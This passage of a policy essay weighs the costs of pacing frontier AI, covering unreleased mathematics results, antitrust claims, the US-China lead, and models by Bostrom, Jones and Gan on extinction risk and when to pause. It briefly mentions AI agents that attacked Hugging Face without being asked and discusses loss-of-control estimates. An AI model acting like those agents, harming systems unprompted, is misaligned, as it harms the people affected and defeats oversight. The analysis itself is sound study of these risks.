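Those who set the limits might hesitate to exempt narrow systems. In the discussion of *The costs of caution*, an essay on an online forum, one commenter argued that caution about large language models need not delay medicine, because most medical progress does not come from them. Another replied that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would threaten civilisation. An exemption would have to depend on what each system could help someone make.

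### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematicians don't need trials or laboratories, so a better model can produce results almost at once. Mathematics therefore provides the best evidence that unreleased systems can do things that released ones cannot, and most of that evidence comes from OpenAI.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. One contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems.

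Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

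A Lean check shows that the steps of a proof follow from one another, but people still have to confirm that the computer checked the same claim the paper makes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how this went wrong with OpenAI's best-known result, on the equations of fluid motion. The table shows the status as of early November 2026.

| Claim | Announced | What outsiders could check |
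|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid motion | 8 September | A Lean proof that probably solves the problem but does not match the written paper |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | All the manuscripts, of which 3 were soon withdrawn, and Lean versions of many |
| Kakeya conjecture, on rotating a needle in a small space | 26 October | The model's output, which experts had begun to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, on the speed of algorithms (a disproof) | 26 October | The model's output, which experts had begun to study |
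| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics | 26 October | Nothing, because five physicists were still considering the 1,147-page proof |

Even with many errors, this would be a remarkable amount of new mathematics. It is harder to say how much of it people would have lost under a limit. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had also produced new results on old problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two models properly, because the company has not released the newer one. Only a limit on training would have held these results back.

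The practical value is also uncertain. Axios suggests that such results could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if correct, reopens the question of how quickly computers can do some tasks in biology and database management. But many physicists care little whether Yang–Mills theory "exists" in the mathematical sense, since its predictions already match their measurements.

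### When a slower frontier reaches everyone else

Companies often make cheap models by copying or shrinking expensive ones, so a limit on the best models would eventually affect people who never use them. How soon depends on how far the cheap models lag behind the best ones.

| User | Distance behind the best models |
|---|---|
| Programmer who always buys the newest model | None |
| User of a leading Chinese model, often open-weight | About 7 months |
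| Typical OpenRouter customer | Roughly a year |
| Someone who waits until a capability costs 90 per cent less | About 16 months |

The third row is a rough calculation from benchmark scores. Most OpenRouter traffic went to models that trailed the best by at least a typical year's improvement. The last row uses one of the slower estimates of how fast the price of GPT-4-level ability fell.

If governments stopped progress at the frontier for a year, a typical OpenRouter customer would notice little during that year, because companies would still be making the previous year's best abilities cheaper. The loss would come the following year, when companies would have no newer abilities to pass on, and customers would end up about a year behind where they would have been.

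A short limit has the advantage that most people keep getting better and cheaper AI while it lasts, and governments can find out whether the time is being well used before the loss has spread far. Cheaper chips and more efficient software would also keep lowering prices. Under a ten-year limit, the improvements in abilities would run out within a year or two, and most users would then depend on better tools and better habits for further gains.

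Some opponents of pacing also stress how much remains to be done with existing AI. Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, opposed pacing in a September opinion piece for *Time*, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). He had argued on his company's website that what matters now is "conversion speed", or how fast businesses turn AI capacity into operating results. Cognizant sells help with this. But if he is right, businesses have plenty of unused capacity, and they would lose less from a slower frontier.

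### Smaller companies and the antitrust suit

Smaller AI companies worry that a slowdown would protect the firms already in front. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He predicts in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that the company with the strongest model would dominate the market after a freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects to a slowdown that companies arrange privately, because it would favour the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers.

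Unlike these critics, Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, does not compete with the companies they criticise. He warned that smaller rivals could have to choose between selling themselves to a leader and closing. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually end up controlling the rules meant to restrain them, and sceptics now apply his argument to Amodei's plan, according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express.

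Much of what a limit gives up depends on whether it freezes every company at its current level or sets a ceiling that all of them may reach. A freeze would preserve Bellamy's six-month gap. Under a ceiling, his institute could catch up, and customers would have more suppliers of the best permitted models than before. Suppose, for example, that only one company offers a certain ability, and it charges $10 per million tokens that cost it $2 to provide. If three rivals reached the same level, the price might fall to $3, and a business that uses 100 million tokens a month would pay $300 for them instead of the $1,000 it would keep paying under a freeze.

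Amodei's proposals are closer to a ceiling, since the tests and waiting periods would affect the most advanced companies first. Those companies would still keep their data centres and customers. Investors did not seem to think slowing down would hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced its own delays, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, although a one-day movement can have many causes.

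On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which makes the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Their main evidence is that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They also cite the "Pacing the Frontier" statement from July.

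American courts usually require evidence that rivals actually agreed, not just that they said similar things in public. If the companies did agree, safety might be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. To calculate damages, the plaintiffs would also have to value models that nobody has released.

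The plaintiffs in the suit object to private agreements more than to slowing down. They accept that a company may slow down on its own and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026), that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption in his essay. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work on safety.

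### The American lead over China

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would catch up. Two analyses from late 2026 conclude, for different reasons, that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. Research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for others, so he estimates that the American laboratory works about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety research and customers.

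Parrack adds that racing can itself cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of them.

He assumes that pacing is good for safety, and his conclusion depends on export controls keeping advanced chips from China. He also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 units to China's one and, by the square-root rule, would work only about 1.3 times as fast.

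ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, looks instead at how much Chinese companies depend on American ones. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured by release date. Chinese developers save effort by training on the answers of American models, copying proven methods and buying older training data cheaply. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding close behind the leader to escape the wind. Based on computing power alone, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would expect an American lead of about 13 months, and they estimate that training on American models' answers cuts that lead in half.

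If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. A cap on computing power for research would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it.

These estimates are uncertain, and conditions are changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the amount of data rivals can extract by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences work, Chinese progress will depend less on what American companies release, so delaying releases will do less to slow it.

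In the worst case for the United States, China's speed would not depend on American progress at all. If American companies then worked at half speed, they would lose six months of their lead every year, and a seven-month lead would be gone in 14 months. But gaining the extra year that Amodei wants takes two years at half speed. Lifland, who wants a slowdown of many years, thinks it will probably need an agreement with China, because the lead would not last that long.

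The prospects for an international agreement are poor but not hopeless. Beijing called the American executives' appeals "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. An agreement would also be hard to verify. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests that could be detected from far away but not underground ones, and outsiders could not see how fast an AI system was improving itself either. The newspaper also describes a model of a two-country race in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints. In that model, cutting off the lagging country's chips does not stop the sprint, but a greater fear of losing control does. Sharing information about accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face might therefore help more than it appears to.

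The cost of precaution depends on whose benefits people count. If Chinese companies took the lead, American firms would lose profits and the American military could lose an advantage, but a hospital in Brazil could still use a Chinese model. The worldwide loss would be smaller than the American one, unless Chinese developers took more risks or their government restricted access.

### Small losses and large guesses

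Almost any limit that delays new models would cause some losses. Programmers and researchers would wait longer for better tools, and users of cheaper models would feel the same delay later. The surveys about giving up chatbots allow a rough upper estimate of the loss to American consumers. The average value of a month's access rose by $26.50 in the eight months to March 2026. If better models caused the whole rise, each month of progress was worth about $4.6 billion a year to the 115 million users. Delaying every company's models by six weeks, as Anthropic has delayed its own, would leave consumers about $6 billion a year worse off, or less than 4 per cent of the total surplus. The real figure is probably lower, because the next survey found no further rise. The estimate excludes losses to businesses.

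The possible loss of cures is much larger, but it depends on guesses that a future model would speed up biology as much as Amodei hopes, that the limit would delay that model, and that trials would be ready to test what it found. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a one-year limit set back a tenfold acceleration by a year, the expected loss would be a little under one ordinary year of medical progress, but nobody has good grounds for choosing 10 per cent over 1 or 50.

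The effects on competition and on the American lead are also uncertain, but governments can influence them much more than they can influence whether a future model could cure cancer. They can let smaller companies catch up to the limit, and they can keep controls on chips while they negotiate with China.

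## When very large benefits and very large harms are both possible

The greater the loss from a restriction, the more probable the harm must be to justify it, but the loss rules out the restriction at every probability only if it is larger than the harm. Some people hope that advanced AI will end most disease, and some fear that it will end humanity. Depending on how people value those two outcomes, they can put the probability of extinction needed to justify a ban below 1 per cent or above 90 per cent.

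### Catastrophes on both sides

Some supporters of precaution would skip this calculation whenever a catastrophe is possible. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against anything that might do serious harm forbids every option, including doing nothing. Such a rule would have forbidden Germany from running its nuclear reactors, because they might have melted down, and from closing them, because the extra coal burned in their place killed people. It would likewise forbid both building an AI that might kill people and withholding one that might cure them.

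Sunstein thinks the rule seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, especially those they already live with. His objection doesn't apply to the weak form of the precautionary principle, because regulators who follow it already weigh costs. He also accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, under which regulators should pay special attention to the worst case while still counting the costs of precaution.

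In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined the claim that the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies preventing it, whatever its probability. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. A common reply to the wager is that some other god might punish believers, and a similar reply works against this case for precaution. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but without it humanity might have no defence against an engineered plague. If possibility is all that counts, the argument gives no way to choose between these two risks.

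Both sides have to offer evidence to get any further. People who fear AI can point to the agents that attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and people who hope for cures can point to AlphaFold. Neither example comes close to proving the extreme outcome, but each is better support than a bare possibility.

### When to plan for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for a limited set of decisions. Suppose one option guarantees 50 and another brings either 60 or a loss of 1,000. Most people would take the 50 without asking about the odds, because the extra 10 hardly matters. If the second option could bring 5,000 instead of 60, they would want to know the odds.

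Gardiner borrowed three conditions from John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, some options must have outcomes they could not accept, and they must care little for gains above the minimum the cautious option guarantees. Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the threats must be realistic, which deals with Manson's objection.

AI meets the first two conditions fairly well. Besides the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of losing control, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists some lower forecasts. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers find medians of 5 to 10 per cent. None of these figures is reliable, and human extinction is clearly unacceptable. The surveys also suggest that the threat is realistic, though some researchers dispute that.

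The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might not care much about having more, but someone with an incurable cancer would care a great deal. If advanced AI could cure them, their gain above the guaranteed minimum would be survival.

The answer also depends on how long the restriction lasts. A permanent ban gives up every cure that only advanced AI could find, whereas a two-year limit postpones them by up to two years. Most people would lose little from the postponement, so maximin is easier to defend for a short limit than for a ban, though it is still hard to defend to anyone who would die during the delay.

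### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to make AI risk a serious subject, asks what would be best for the people now alive, leaving out everyone who might be born later. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, so at that rate a person would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when:

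(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97 per cent

The result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good.

Bostrom assumes that the medical success follows if the launch goes well. Suppose instead that a successful launch had only a 10 per cent chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise left people with their 40. Life expectancy after a successful launch would average 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, the limit would be about 25 per cent.

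He does not claim that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. When a reader on the forum where he posted the paper thought he did, he replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, given its assumptions. For example, it values a year of life at the age of 1,000 as much as next year, though few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The model also leaves out how the gains are shared. He adds in the paper that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

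### How long to wait for safer systems

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a price, because some people die each year who would have lived if a launch had gone well. They should keep waiting as long as:

yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe > (yearly chance of dying now × chance that a launch would go well) − yearly chance of dying after a launch

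If people have 40 years left to live on average, their yearly chance of dying is 2.5 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, waiting makes sense when a year of research would cut that risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The table lists the best delays for four starting risks, taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | 5 per cent risk | 20 per cent risk | 50 per cent risk | 80 per cent risk |
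|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10 per cent | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are short, because fast research soon makes the system safe enough and very slow research is seldom worth waiting for. But a short delay can leave a substantial risk. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, people in the model launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if research removes half each year.

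Some of the short delays become very long if people care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life are then less worth gambling on. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a 50 per cent risk and research that removes 1 per cent of that risk a year, the best delay is 29 years instead of none. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

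The model also overstates the loss from a short delay. Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the 2.5 per cent he assumes. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so his figure is more reasonable for a delay of several decades than for one of two years.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study the system itself and get its help. Progress is fastest in the first weeks and months, then slows. Under those assumptions, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. These tests give waiting option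 value, because developers do best to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones.

People would disagree about the right launch date even if they agreed about the risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with 10 years left to live would want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. He argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier, because old, sick and poor people have the least to lose.

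He is also wary of how governments would carry out a pause. It might come too early and discredit later ones, shift the work to less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. If hardware kept improving meanwhile, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. He thinks it is less risky for a leading company to use its own lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up.

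### Future people, unequal gains and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for years, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom can disown the conclusion by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies, while politicians may take it literally. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and a calculation of their life expectancy leaves out that wish. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

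Bostrom replied to similar complaints on the forum that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. In the paper, he expects the effects of people's concern for their families to roughly cancel out, since an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake while the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandparent's.

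The benefits and harms don't cancel out for people not yet born. One forum commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and reran Bostrom's model with a later AI launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that sacrifice would lengthen the best delay from about 9 years to almost 20. The risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent.

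Another commenter asked whether anyone would kill 97 per cent of humanity to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than 40, so this would be an improvement under the simple model. It would also leave survivors to have children, whereas Bostrom's gamble would probably leave nobody. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that such a lottery would leave the survivors and the dead very unequal. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on values that the model leaves out.

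Others doubted that everyone would get the treatment. In Bostrom's calculations, a successful launch benefits everyone alive, but a few people who controlled superintelligence might keep the gains or use it to dominate everyone else. Some commenters thought the result could be worse than death, which is the worst outcome in the model. Bostrom considers how the best launch date differs between old and young or rich and poor, but leaves out the question of who would control the benefits.

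Ordinary medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence, which would greatly reduce the benefits lost by waiting. Bostrom agrees and considers a case in which deaths fall sharply before the launch, but he gives no probability for it. He notes that research on slowing ageing has progressed slowly so far.

Counting future people changes the answer far more than any of these adjustments. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling other star systems loses at least ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. By his calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

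He had already observed in the 2003 paper that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die before the benefits arrived. He works out that case in detail in the 2026 paper, so the difference between the two papers is not simply a change of mind.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument from future people gives the risk of extinction so much weight that AI has to be judged by a different method from housing policy or medicine. Multiplying a tiny change in risk by trillions of hypothetical lives can also justify almost any sacrifice now, so anyone who uses the 2003 argument needs good reason to think that a particular delay would reduce the risk at all.

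### How much extra income is worth

In the economist Charles Jones's (2024) basic example, AI raises income by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have reached. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's spending.

People in the model should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending, reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk, which is 10 here. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

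| γ | Years of AI use | Income at the end, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2 per cent |

The growth and the danger are the same in every row. When γ is 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become enormously rich. When it is 2, the usual assumption, they stop after a few years, because more income adds little to lives that are already good.

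This is a mathematical version of Gardiner's condition about gains. But Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because they would then be risking death to gain years of life rather than income they hardly need. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on the medical benefits, which are the hardest to predict.

Jones's basic model assumes that AI is equally dangerous every year and that nobody can make it safer. Later work has added safety progress. Jones also treats society as one person with an average income, although extra income matters far more to a poor family than to a rich one. Slower growth would therefore hurt poor countries more than the table suggests, unless governments could protect those countries' growth while limiting frontier AI.

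### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom would save a pause for the moment when the dangerous system exists. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan finds in his main case that a month of pause is worth more early than late. He uses the same 18-month scenario as in his study of who should pay for safety work, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control. In it, danger comes from running the current model and from building a stronger one. Because stronger models are much more dangerous, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

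Pausing stops the danger from building stronger models but not the danger from the one already running. A month's pause therefore saves:

(share of later danger that a month of research removes × danger still ahead) − danger from the current model during the month

At the start, the current model is fairly safe, and a month of research at the laboratory's usual level removes about 8 per cent of all later danger. Pausing for that month lowers the chance of losing control from 75 to about 72 per cent. By about the sixteenth month, the current model is so dangerous, and so little lies ahead to protect, that pausing for another month does more harm than good.

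A one-year pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, lowers the risk to 15 per cent. Gan also tries a case in which stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful. The best time to start the pause then moves to the tenth month. But the later pause lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points more than an immediate one, so pausing early gives up little risk reduction even if Bostrom is right about how safety research improves.

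The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Gan's first month already requires an AI that can do the work of software engineers. His result does not support a pause years before such systems exist. Whether to pause before or after building the most dangerous system depends on how well lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones, which researchers can test to some extent now.

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a delay of no more than a year. In his scenario, without any safety research, the final model's monthly danger would be 57 times the ceiling. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no plan could keep both promises. If it were at least 69 per cent as productive, a laboratory could keep them by spending a year entirely on safety, then developing at its original pace while still using all its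 spare computing power for safety. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. If research were exactly 69 per cent as productive, the chance of losing control would be 8 per cent.

If safety research achieved nothing, a cap on capability research that delayed the final model by a year would raise the chance of losing control by about 5 percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models and learn nothing useful. This is a good reason to measure what a slowdown achieves while it lasts.

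The 8 per cent that research removes each month comes from Gan's reading of the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured it. He assumes that laboratories obey the rules and represents rivals only by the one-year deadline. He reports the services customers lose separately from the risk and puts no value on cures or lives, so a regulator would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.
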